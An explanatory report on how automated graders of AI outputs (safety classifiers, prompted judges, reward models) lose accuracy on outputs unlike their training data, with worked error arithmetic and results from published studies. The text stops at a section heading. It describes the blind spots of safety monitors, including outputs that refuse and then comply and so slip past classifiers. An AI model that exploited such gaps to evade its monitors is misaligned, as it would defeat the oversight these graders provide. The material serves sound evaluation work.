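# Automated graders of AI outputs when used on outputs unlike their training data

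## Automated graders and what it means to use one off its training distribution

An automated grader is a model that assigns a score or verdict to the output of another model, called the evaluated model. Developers and outside testers use graders to count how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, to compare versions of a system, and to supply the signal that trains new models. A grader's training distribution is the population of inputs, outputs and labels that its training examples came from. Outputs are off-distribution when they differ from that population in a way that can change the grader's errors. For example, they may come from a newer model, be in a different language or format, or cover a different subject. This happens routinely because evaluated models keep changing after the grader's training has ended.

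The main reason to automate grading is that human grading is expensive and slow, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, which also notes that the volume of evaluations has grown. A modest test of 2,000 requests, put to ten models under five conditions, yields 100,000 outputs. At two minutes each, one person would need more than 3,300 hours to read them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, gives consistency as a second reason, because one grader can apply the same criteria to every model. It also warns that automation leads evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score easily, and it asks them to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Much of the difficulty with graders lies in keeping that sample representative, because one that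 was representative last year may not be now.

### Three kinds of grader

A safety classifier is a grader fine-tuned on labelled examples to mark outputs as harmful or harmless. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a multilingual one. It takes a task description, a safety policy listing harm categories, and the conversation, and returns a label (safe, controversial or unsafe), the category of harm and, for a model's response, whether the response was a refusal. Its developers trained it on more than 1.19 million examples. They validated it in the usual way, by running it on public collections of labelled outputs and reporting an F1 score, which combines two of the error measures defined below. The scores vary a good deal. In its stricter setting, the mid-sized version scores 92.7 on one English collection of responses and 69.8 on another.

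A prompted judge is a general language model that grades by following written instructions, without needing to be trained for the task. In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026), the judge receives a grading category, the criteria, the possible scores with a description of each, and the relevant project files. It returns a number and a brief comment. Some evaluators also show the judge a few graded examples. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its statistical method with a hypothetical researcher who does this.

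Automated graders are usually validated by measuring how often they agree with people. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity, three annotators labelled 1,000 responses, and the two judges matched the majority label on 90.8% and 91.5% of the cases they could grade. Agreement was lowest where the prompt hid its purpose. Raw agreement also overstates how good a judge is when one label dominates. If 90% of outputs are harmless, a judge that marks everything harmless agrees with people 90% of the time but detects no harmful outputs. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) object to the common reliance on exact-match agreement because it does not correct for chance.

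The training distribution of a judge that never saw a grading example has two parts. One is its general training, which determines the languages, subjects and styles it handles well and which outsiders can seldom inspect. The other is the set of examples on which someone tuned its instructions. NAAIMES notes that evaluators may need to refine a rubric on early outputs so that it captures the range of responses. The AI developer Anthropic describes a similar routine for Bloom, its tool for generating behavioural evaluations, in which users adjust the configuration and prompts on sample evaluations before they launch large runs. Such tuning doesn't change the judge's weights, but it fits the instructions to the outputs people looked at while tuning. A rubric that separates good from bad among one model's short English answers may not help grade another model's long ones.

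A reward model learns from comparisons between outputs and usually supplies the training signal for another model. Given a prompt and a response, it typically returns a single number. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard training objective. For a prompt p with a preferred response a and a rejected response b, the objective is to minimise −log σ(R(p, a) − R(p, b)), where R is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 3.2 has no fixed meaning, and a cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable outputs has to be checked separately.

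*RewardBench* (2024) validates reward models by counting how often they rank the chosen response above the rejected one, with 50% as chance. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), concludes that a good score on such a benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for use in training. The three kinds of grader overlap because some reward models write a critique before they score, and developers sometimes use a prompted judge as a reward model.

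### Counting a grader's errors

Suppose people carefully label 1,000 outputs and judge 100 of them harmful, and a grader correctly classifies 95% of the harmful outputs and 95% of the harmless ones.

| | Grader marks harmful | Grader marks harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Truly harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the grader marks as harmful, 95 of 100. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it marks as harmless, 855 of 900. Both are 95%. Precision is the share of outputs marked harmful that really are harmful, 95 of 140, or 68%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. Prevalence, the true share of harmful outputs, is 10%. The grader marks 14% of outputs as harmful because its 45 false alarms outnumber its 5 misses.

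Now suppose the same evaluated model produces a second batch of 1,000 outputs in a format that the grader handles badly. Again 100 of the outputs are harmful, but the grader's sensitivity has dropped to 60% while its specificity is unchanged. It flags 60 harmful outputs and, as before, 45 harmless ones, so the reported rate of harmful outputs is 10.5%. That is a quarter lower than for the first batch, although the evaluated model has not changed.

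The second figure is also closer to the true 10% than the first, because the 45 false alarms more than offset the 40 harmful outputs the grader missed. A reported rate that looks right is therefore poor evidence that the grader found the harmful outputs. Overall accuracy also barely reveals the problem, since it falls only from 95% to 91.5%.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give the general formula:

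reported rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

It follows that when two models differ in prevalence, the grader shrinks the difference by a constant factor, sensitivity + specificity − 1. This is Youden's J, which is 0 for a grader no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. In the example J falls from 0.90 to 0.55. Two models with true rates of 10% and 20% would appear 9 points apart under the first grader and 5.5 under the second. (Statisticians can run the formula backwards to correct a reported rate, provided they know the error rates on the outputs at hand.)

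Collot and colleagues argue for choosing graders by J, or by balanced accuracy, which gives the same ranking. That is right for comparing models but less obviously right for other purposes. In one of their cases, where 8.3% of outputs were in violation, the grader with the better J (0.61 against 0.49) gave a rate of 19.6%, while the other grader gave 11.6%. The grader with the better J preserves differences between models better, even though its estimate is further from the actual rate.

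Many graders give each output a score, and someone decides how high the score must be for the output to count as harmful. The measures so far all describe a grader with that cutoff fixed, whereas AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all possible cutoffs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Confidence calibration is a separate property, meaning that among the outputs to which a grader assigns an 80% probability of harm, for example, about 80% are harmful. Halving all of a well-calibrated grader's stated probabilities would make it poorly calibrated without changing its AUROC.

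### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians have a vocabulary for mismatches between training and use. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) credits a popular version of it to Moreno-Torres and colleagues. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) works out how each type of shift affects an estimate of prevalence. Here, X is the output as the grader receives it and Y is its correct label.

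In label shift, the proportion of harmful outputs changes, but harmful and harmless outputs each look the same as before, so the distribution of Y changes while the distribution of X within each class does not. For example, an evaluator might validate a grader on a collection that is half harmful and then run it on ordinary traffic in which 1% of outputs are harmful. Sensitivity, specificity, J and AUROC stay the same because they depend only on the distributions within each class. But if sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, precision falls from 95% to 16%. The grader's probabilities also become miscalibrated, because an output with an 80% probability of harm in the balanced collection has a probability of only about 4% in the traffic. The reported rate of harm falls, as it should, but to 5.9% rather than the true 1%.

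Pure label shift is the mildest case and probably rare. It requires each class to keep the same appearance, which González and colleagues concede is hard to ensure or verify in practice. Medicine has the same problem with diagnostic tests. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, but Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) report in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare.

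The second view looks like the safer guide for graders. For example, Qwen Team drew unsafe training responses from base models, which have had no safety training, because safety-trained models rarely produce any. Harmful responses were therefore more common in the training data than in a careful chatbot's outputs, and there is little reason to expect the few that such a chatbot produces to resemble a base model's.

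Covariate shift means that the outputs change but the rule for labelling them stays the same. For example, a grader trained on short chat replies might be used on long reasoning transcripts that a human labeller could still label under the old policy. This shift can affect every measure in the previous section. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that nearly all the fine-tuned judges tested did worse on questions absent from their training, and Liu and colleagues compile similar drops in performance for reward models when the responses come from a different model or the questions get harder.

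Sensitivity can drop even if the grader performs as before on each kind of output. Suppose it catches 95% of openly harmful answers and 40% of those in coded language. If coded answers go from a tenth of the harmful outputs to half, sensitivity falls from 89.5% to 67.5%. González and colleagues point out that a grader's stated probabilities are often unreliable where training examples were sparse, and off-distribution outputs come from those regions. In principle, these probabilities could stay accurate under covariate shift, since the relation between output and label doesn't change.

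Concept shift is a change in what counts as harmful. Qwen Team complain that the safety policies behind different graders and datasets conflict, so this shift can appear as soon as an evaluator downloads someone else's classifier. For example, a new policy that counts personalised drug-dosage advice as harmful would reclassify 60 outputs in the table, of which the grader had marked 3 as harmful. The outputs and verdicts would stay the same, so the grader would still report 14.0%. But 160 outputs would now be harmful and the grader would have caught 98 of them, so sensitivity would be 61%. Precision, J, AUROC and calibration can all change too, because the correct labels have changed. The grader's scores can't reveal this shift, so someone has to label outputs under the new policy to detect it.

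The three types occur together in practice, and sometimes they cannot be told apart even in theory. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift fails when new inputs have no counterpart in the training data. If a grader's training policy dealt only with conversation, and the grader then reads a log of an AI agent deleting files, the question of whether the policy changed has no answer, because the policy never covered that case.

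### Coverage gaps, noise and thresholds

A coverage gap is a kind of output on which the grader's error rates are much worse than its validation results suggest. A disappointing result doesn't always indicate a coverage gap, because estimates also vary by chance. If true sensitivity is 95%, a sample of 100 harmful outputs will often give an estimate of 92% or 97%, but hardly ever 60%. Prompted judges add more noise, since the same judge may score the same output differently on two occasions. Averaging over repeated calls removes that noise but leaves any consistent error in place. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes this effect as "replication sharpens a biased number" in a study of essay grading.

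A change in the grader can look like a change in the outputs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of the same judges score a fixed pool of research proposals, and one upgrade made the scores more lenient. An evaluator who sees a reported rate change should first check that the same grader version, with the same instructions, produced both figures.

A badly chosen threshold is harder to distinguish from a coverage gap, because both show up as poor sensitivity or poor specificity. They differ in whether the grader still ranks harmful outputs above harmless ones. If a grader gives lower scores to everything in Thai, harmful and harmless alike, the threshold chosen for English will miss many harmful outputs. But harmful outputs still score above harmless ones, so AUROC among the Thai outputs is still high, and a lower threshold for Thai repairs most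 of the damage. If instead the scores of harmful and harmless Thai outputs overlap, changing the threshold only trades misses for false alarms. This is a coverage gap, and it needs a different grader or human readers. In one human audit of safety graders, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found performance near chance that no change of threshold could fix.

Users of Qwen3Guard set a coarse threshold by deciding whether "controversial" counts as unsafe. For the largest version, counting it as unsafe raises the F1 score from 76.0 to 91.4 on one collection of user prompts and lowers it from 82.8 to 68.9 on another. A low score on either collection could be mistaken for a gap in the grader's training, when much of it comes from where the threshold is set and whose policy it follows.

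Coverage gaps are hard to see in averages. If 10 of the 100 harmful outputs in the table were of a kind the grader never catches, and it caught 95% of the rest, its overall sensitivity would be 85.5%. Most evaluators would accept that figure, even though the grader would be useless for that kind of output.

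## Checking what the grader was trained on

A grader can perform well on average and still be unreliable on kinds of output missing from its training sample. A description of that sample often indicates where to look for these gaps, and a user can read it quickly before paying anyone to label outputs. Although it doesn't give an error rate, it shows how the outputs at hand differ from those the grader learned from, so the user can have the most different ones labelled first.

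### An inventory of the training sample

The user should find out which models wrote the training outputs, which prompts produced them, and what languages, formats and dates the outputs cover. The user also needs to know who or what labeled the outputs, and which definition of harm the labels follow.

The safety classifier that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, is a good first case because its developers documented it in some detail and evaluators still use it. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), for example, uses it with its original instructions. According to *HarmBench* (2024), the developers wrote templates for producing varied completions of the benchmark's requests, then trained the classifier in 15 rounds. In each round, they sampled 10,000 to 15,000 completions from a pool of 10 to 20 chat models,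 had GPT-4 label them, and kept those where GPT-4's label differed from the current classifier's. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, on everything kept so far.

| | HarmBench classifier's sample | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Source models and dates | 10 to 20 chat models, up to early 2024 | Every later model, including those that write long reasoning transcripts |
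| Prompts | Templates applied to the benchmark's own harmful requests | Ambiguous requests, which the developers removed |
| Language | English, judging by the published requests | Other languages |
| Format | One request and one completion | Long conversations, logs of an agent's actions |
| Labels | GPT-4, with instructions tuned to match human labels | Human labels on the training outputs themselves |
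| Definition of harm | The output carries out the requested behaviour or clearly tries to | Any test of whether the content would work |

The developers deliberately removed ambiguous requests because they wanted only requests that almost nobody would make for a benign reason. A request for encryption code, for example, could come from a security developer or from someone writing ransomware. Removing such requests makes the benchmark cleaner, but it also means the classifier was trained on few of the dual-use requests that cause most of the disagreement in ordinary traffic.

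The classifier's definition of harmful matters just as much. Under its written rules, vague or very short answers do not count as harmful, nor do answers that merely discuss the behaviour. An answer to a coding request must contain actual code to count, but the code does not have to run, because the developers wanted to measure a model's willingness separately from its ability. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model hands out working malware will therefore find false alarms among the verdicts that the developers would call correct.

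GPT-4 supplied the labels, so the loop trained the classifier to repeat GPT-4's consistent errors. *HarmBench* reports that the classifier's agreement with GPT-4 rose steadily over the 15 rounds. Its agreement with people on the training outputs is unknown, because people labelled only the validation set.

A larger training sample can have the same kind of gap. Qwen3Guard was trained on roughly a hundred times as many examples as there were completions in one HarmBench round. But in *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) class it with Meta's Llama Guard as a safety classifier built for user prompts and model responses. They tested both on ATBench, a collection of agent trajectories (records of the steps a model took with its tools). Llama Guard 3 got an F1 score of 7.3, and two sizes of Qwen3Guard got 9.8 and 8.3. The same Qwen3Guard models scored 56.7 and 70.4 on DynaBench, which tests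 judgement under user-written policies.

The mismatch is even clearer with specialised classifiers. PolicyGuard-4B, which was trained to detect violations of a stated policy, scored 87.6 on the benchmark for that task and 7.1 on ATBench. A user with agent logs to grade could have predicted poor performance from the format entry alone.

### Validation sets that overlap with training

The inventory should also cover the validation set, because the reported accuracy depends on it. *HarmBench* reports 93.2% agreement between its classifier and human labels on about 600 outputs. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reuses 596 of them and reports that three people labelled each output, with the majority deciding the final label.

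The 93.2% figure is best read as an optimistic estimate, even for chat models of early 2024, because it did not come from a clean test on unfamiliar material. The validation outputs were responses to requests from the same benchmark as the training requests. The developers tuned GPT-4's instructions until it scored well on the validation set, then used GPT-4 to label the training data. They also tracked accuracy on the validation set from round to round. These practices are common, but each probably raised the figure a little.

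The developers also used the classifier's own verdicts to choose the outputs, so that the set would contain both positive and negative examples. This can badly distort the estimated sensitivity. In the second batch in the previous section, the grader flagged 105 outputs, 60 of them harmful, and passed 895, 40 of them harmful, so its true sensitivity was 60%. An evaluator who labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs from that batch would find about 57 harmful ones in the first group and 4 or 5 in the second. Without correcting for the unequal sampling rates, the evaluator would estimate sensitivity at about 93%.

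*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports only 82.5% agreement for the HarmBench classifier on the same human-labelled set. The classifier seems stable, since *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* ran a compressed copy of it and reproduced 98.7% of the stored verdicts. The difference between the two agreement figures may come from the instructions, the choice of outputs or the handling of labels. Anyone planning to quote either figure would do better to rerun the classifier first.

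A mismatch found in an inventory of a grader's training data is a risk, but it does not always reduce accuracy. *HarmMetric Eval* also reports that a classifier fine-tuned on about 300 examples from other sources, partly under different criteria, agreed with the HarmBench labels more often than HarmBench's own classifier did.

A second grader is a weaker check on the first if the two share training data. Alongside its main classifier, *HarmBench* provides another, built on a different base model but fine-tuned on half of the same examples. On the validation set the main classifier made 41 errors and the other made 51, with 26 in common. If the errors were independent, only about four would coincide. Some outputs are hard for any grader, and some human labels are probably wrong, so the shared training data need not explain the whole excess. Even so, agreement between these two classifiers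 is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones would be. *HarmBench* takes the error counts as evidence that the two are distinct enough for one to guide the search for attacks while the other scores the results, which may be right for that purpose.

Overlap also arises because the field reuses a small number of public datasets. Pham and colleagues built a classifier, UniGuard-0.6B, from cases in WildGuard, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. They then checked that it had kept its old abilities on eight tests, six of which come from those same four collections. F1 changed by an average of −0.35 points, which shows that the training did little damage on familiar data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that the largest Qwen3Guard scored 91.0% on public prompts and 33.8% on 145 newly written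 ones. The gap may reflect contamination, but the new prompts were also designed to be subtle, so the effects of novelty and difficulty can't be separated.

### Why rare and missing outputs cause gaps

Training adjusts a grader to reduce its average loss, a numerical measure of error, over all the training examples. If the examples fall into groups, the average can be written as

average loss = sum over groups of (group's share of the examples) × (average loss within the group)

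A group that makes up 1% of the training examples has a weight of 0.01, however important it may be later. A grader that is wrong about every output in that group and right about everything else scores 99% on data like its training data, but only 60% on an evaluation where the group makes up 40% of the outputs.

The developers would have had trouble noticing the grader's errors on the rare group. A validation set of 600 outputs drawn from the same population would contain about six from that group. If a new version of the grader got half of them right instead of none, overall accuracy would rise by half a percentage point, about as much as it would vary by chance.

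Large models can often fit rare groups as well as common ones, so a group with a small weight in training won't necessarily be ignored. The number of examples also matters. One per cent of a million examples is 10,000, which may be plenty to learn from, while one per cent of a thousand is ten.

If developers know which outputs the grader will be used on, they can reweight the training examples to match. In the case above, they would multiply the loss on the rare group by 40, which raises its share from 1% to 40%, and multiply the loss on everything else by about 0.61. Training then minimizes the right average loss, but reweighting adds no information. With 10,000 examples in total, the rare group still has only 100. By the usual formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights), the reweighted sample is worth about 611 equally weighted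 examples. Reweighting also multiplies the effect of any peculiarities in those 100 examples, including a few wrong labels.

Reweighting the training data can't teach a grader about a kind of output the data doesn't contain, such as agent logs when every example is an English chat reply. A group's weight is its share of the outputs being graded in use divided by its share of the training data, and for a missing group the second share is zero. Two graders could give identical verdicts on every training example and opposite verdicts on every output of the missing kind, and their training losses would be equal however the examples are weighted.

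HarmBench's loop had this limit. The developers kept the completions on which GPT-4 and the classifier disagreed, which gave difficult cases a larger share of the training sample. But the loop could only select from what the templates and the 10 to 20 chat models produced.

### Shortcut cues

When an output is unlike anything in the training data, the grader's verdict depends on which features it learned to rely on. Some of these are shortcut cues, which predict the label in the training data but aren't what makes an output harmful. For example, a chatbot that opens by apologising and saying it can't help usually stops there, so in ordinary chat data that opening is a good sign that the answer is harmless. A grader that relied on the opening alone would do well in validation but would miss an answer that apologises and then gives harmful instructions anyway.

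HarmBench tested several graders on sets that expose this kind of weakness. One set contains outputs from a model without safety training that was prompted to begin with a refusal and then comply. Another contains harmless text from an instruction dataset, and a third contains harmful answers to a different request from the one shown to the grader. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the graders. One is GPT-4, prompted with the judging instructions from PAIR, an earlier attack method.

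| Grader | Refuses, then complies | Harmless text | Harmful answer to a different request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 50.8 | 99.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4 with PAIR's instructions | 89.0 | 100.0 | 78.7 |
| HarmBench classifier | 95.7 | 98.0 | 93.4 |

Llama Guard made almost no mistakes on the harmless text but missed about half of the answers that refuse and then comply. Reliance on refusal phrases could explain this, but so could Llama Guard's own definition of harm. Grading the same answers with the refusal deleted would separate the two explanations. The last column is even harder to interpret, because HarmBench counts a harmful answer to the wrong request as a failed attack, whereas a general safety classifier could reasonably mark it as harmful.

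Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, studied shortcuts on a larger scale. For each of 69 pairs of datasets, they fine-tuned reward models on one dataset to choose the response that better follows an instruction, then tested them on the other, which came from a different source. In some pairs, the two datasets differed greatly in subject, difficulty or format. Other pairs tested for a particular mistake. In one of these, the better response was always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test.

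Large changes of subject reduced accuracy surprisingly little. A reward model built on Meta's LLaMA-30B and trained to compare answers to Python programming problems picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, where chance is 50%. The reward models did much worse on the probing pairs. After training on a general mix of instructions, they often preferred a response that disobeyed the instruction when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying.

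Clymer and colleagues then compared the reward models with a crude rule that needs no fine-tuning, which is to pick the response that is more probable under the underlying language model. On the test data, the reward models agreed with this rule 70% of the time and with the correct answer only 66% of the time. Clymer and colleagues found little evidence that the reward models had learned the rule as a shortcut in training. If they had, those whose training data rewarded the rule more should have followed it more closely later, but the correlation was only 0.2. It remained unexplained why the reward models and the rule make so many of the same mistakes.

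This makes it harder to judge from an inventory how far outputs are from the training data. Programming and history are very different subjects, but whatever features identified a good answer in one seem to have worked in the other. A reward model that relies on length will be misled even by a similar-looking set of general instructions if longer answers tend to be better in one set and worse in the other. The user should ask which easy cues separated good answers from bad ones in the training sample, and whether those cues still hold in the outputs being graded.

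Accuracy on familiar data did not reliably indicate accuracy on unfamiliar data either. On the 15 hardest pairs, standard fine-tuning reached 94% accuracy on data like its training data, the highest of any method tested. On unfamiliar data, it gained only 4 points over the crude rule, out of a possible 48 or so. The method that did best on unfamiliar data gained 12 points and had 86% accuracy on familiar data, but was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 pairs. Larger models did better when the subject changed but no better, on average, on the probing pairs.

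### Changes in prompts, changes in responses

Clymer and colleagues usually changed the prompts and responses together, but LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) changed them separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They started with a reward model that compared English summaries, then machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

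| Source texts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the fall from 72.3% to 65.7% removes about 30% of the reward model's advantage over guessing. Translating only the source texts removes about 9%. The calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, also rose when the summaries changed. In another test, the researchers randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the responses. The reward model was most overconfident when the damage was mild. When the damage was severe, its confidence fell too, and the gap nearly closed.

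One small reward model and one summarising task can't establish a general rule, and machine translation may have blurred real differences in quality between summaries. But the direction of the result makes sense, since the grader has to judge the response. The result suggests that a user who can check only part of the inventory should start with the models that wrote the training outputs, because keeping the test prompts fixed gives little protection if a new model answers them.

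Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, kept the training comparisons the same and varied the kind of reward model. An explicit reward model is a separate grader, trained with the objective given in the previous section. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips that step and trains the language model itself on the comparisons. The result can still serve as a grader, because it implies a score for any response y to a prompt x:

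implied score = β × log(π(y given x) / π₀(y given x))

Here π is the probability that the trained model assigns to the response, π₀ is the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to it, and β is a constant.

The researchers trained both kinds of grader on each of three preference datasets, using three base models, and tested them on five other datasets each time. On data like the training data, the two kinds performed about equally, with the explicit reward model more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On data unlike the training data, it was more accurate in more than 90%. The difference in accuracy averaged 3 points and was at most 7. It persisted when the researchers changed only the prompts or only the models that wrote the responses.

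The gap is modest, but no amount of validation on familiar data would have revealed it. It also had a cost later on. When Lin and colleagues used each reward model to label data for two more rounds of training, the resulting chatbots beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time with the explicit one and 11.1% with the implicit one. (In such training the evaluated model's outputs move as it is optimised, which creates a shift of its own.)

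All three experiments used models that are now far behind the leading ones, so their exact figures shouldn't be applied to a current grader. The weakness has persisted, and Liu and colleagues find it especially in reward models that return only a score, without a critique. They add that language models that grade by writing critiques tend to grade better the better they reason, at least in mathematics and coding. A stronger base model may therefore help, though mathematics and coding have clearer right answers than most questions of harm.

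Recent safety classifiers show the same pattern, with larger drops. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined nine public datasets, relabelled all 32,460 items under one set of categories, and fine-tuned existing classifiers on seven of the datasets. It kept the other two, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, for testing.

| Fine-tuned classifier | F1, familiar sources | F1, held-out sources | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, held-out sources |
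|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 91.4 | 46.4 | 89.2% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.3 | 36.9 | 89.0% | 81.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5 | 66.1 | 88.2% | 84.8% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 90.9 | 65.6 | 88.6% | 83.9% |

The four classifiers' F1 scores are within a point of each other on sources seen in training but differ by up to 29 points on held-out sources, even though all four were trained on the same examples. Judged by accuracy alone, the classifiers appear to have very few problems on the held-out sources.

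F1 drops when harm becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and the held-out sources contain less unsafe material. The published accuracy and F1 figures allow a rough check of how much this matters, because together they determine what share of all items a classifier correctly marked as unsafe: F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1)), with both measures written as fractions. On the held-out sources this gives 15.4% for ShieldGemma-9B, Google's classifier, and 7.3% for Qwen3Guard-4B. At least 15.4% of the items must therefore have been unsafe, so Qwen3Guard-4B caught fewer than half of them. On familiar sources the same reasoning puts its sensitivity at 84% or higher, so most of its drop in F1 reflects worse detection rather than rarer unsafe material.

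The fine-tuning may have contributed. Pham and colleagues tested the smallest Qwen3Guard without it and got F1 scores of 74.7 on ToxicChat and 78.8 on the OpenAI dataset. The comparison is loose because Mo and colleagues had changed the labels, but it suggests that learning new categories may have made the classifier lose some of what it had learned before. A user who fine-tunes a downloaded grader should count the new examples as part of its training data and retest it on the old kinds of output. Both held-out datasets also consist mainly of user prompts, so the exact drops may not apply to grading model outputs.

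### Widening the training sample

The natural remedy is to collect more varied training data, and recent experiments indicate which kind of variety helps. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a small grader to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a task would succeed. The grader judges success rather than harm, but the experiment separates two sources of variety that usually change together, the models that produced the attempts and the benchmarks that supplied the tasks. At test time, the grader receives four successful and four failed attempts at each new task and judges the remaining attempts by which group they resemble.

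The researchers had three models attempt tasks from three benchmarks, covering customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. A grader trained on one model's attempts reached an average AUROC of 0.795 on attempts by a model absent from its training data. Training on two models' attempts raised the average to 0.835, not far below the score of about 0.86 on models the grader was trained on. All the models attempted the same tasks, so adding a second model added no new subject matter. It did add training examples, which may explain part of the gain, although the number of training steps was the same. The score improved whichever of the three models was left out.

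Training on more benchmarks gave no such benefit on unfamiliar ones. A grader trained on customer service scored 0.619 on medical diagnosis, and adding function calling to its training raised that only to 0.623. The same grader with random, untrained weights scored 0.678. In every test on an unseen benchmark, the trained grader did no better than the untrained one, and usually did clearly worse. Including the target benchmark in training fixed the problem, and a grader trained on all three benchmarks did nearly as well on each as one trained on that benchmark alone.

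This gives a user some reason to trust a grader with a new model's outputs on familiar tasks, provided it was trained on outputs from several models, but no reason to trust it on a new subject. The evidence covers only three models and three benchmarks, and a safety classifier could behave differently. Still, anyone who claims that variety in one part of the training data, such as the models, makes up for a lack of variety in another, such as the subjects, should have to provide evidence.

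Pham and colleagues widened the range of formats in the training data. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them, so that the same case could appear as a prompt, a response, a conversation, an agent's log or a log of several agents working together. They then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on the result to produce UniGuard-0.6B. Besides the usual classification loss, the training includes a term that makes the internal representations of different versions of a case more similar, and another that penalises confidence when the versions get inconsistent verdicts.

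| F1 score | ATBench (agent logs) | PolicyGuardBench (stated policies) | DynaBench (user-written policies) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the rewritten cases, classification loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| UniGuard-0.6B, all three losses | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |

The average gain is 45 points, about 32 of which came from fine-tuning on the rewritten cases with an ordinary loss. The more elaborate training added the rest and also made calibration much better. For agent logs, a thousand cases in the right formats helped more than the million or so examples used to train the original classifier. When the researchers removed one format at a time, the two kinds of agent log mattered most.

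"Unseen" has a narrow meaning in these tests. UniGuard-0.6B was trained on agent logs, and ATBench differed from those logs in layout and source. The policy benchmarks were new in a stronger sense, because their verdicts depend on rules supplied with the input. All the training logs were synthetic, and real ones may be messier. Pham and colleagues make no claim about new subjects, new tools or kinds of failure missing from their data. For those, a user still needs labelled outputs like the ones to be graded.

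## Drawing and labelling a test sample from the outputs to be graded

To find out how often a grader is wrong on new outputs, an evaluator has to have people label a sample of them and compare those labels with the grader's. The labelled outputs are the audit sample, which some papers call a calibration set. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, complains that evaluators often settle for a convenience sample, seldom justify its size, and discard the human labels once agreement looks high enough. When harmful outputs are rare, these habits can keep evaluators from noticing that a grader misses half of them.

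### Benchmarks, held-out data and the evaluation's own outputs

A public benchmark is the easiest test sample to get, because someone has already labelled it. Running the grader on it shows whether the grader works as its developers intended and how it compares with other graders on the same material. The result is weak evidence of how the grader performs on other material, and the developers may have trained the grader on the benchmark.

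Testing a grader on examples that its developers set aside before training shows whether it learned something general or memorised its training examples, but only for outputs of the same kind. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected 41,944 responses from seven open models and had a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, label them. Before any further training, Llama Guard 3 caught 45% of the responses labelled harmful, with a precision of 17%. After fine-tuning on part of the collection, it caught 88% of the harmful responses in the held-out part, with a precision of 75%. The held-out prompts were new, but they came from the same four sources, the same seven models answered them, and Gemini labelled the answers. The fine-tuned grader could still make the earlier errors on responses from an eighth model.

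Only a sample from the evaluation's own outputs measures the grader errors that affect the reported result. This kind of sample costs the most, and it goes out of date when the evaluated model, the prompts or the grader's instructions change. It also can't include outputs used to tune the grader, because those count as training data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends tuning a judge on other data and, if it then does badly on the audit sample, improving it and testing it again on a held-out set.

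### Defining the population and dividing it into groups
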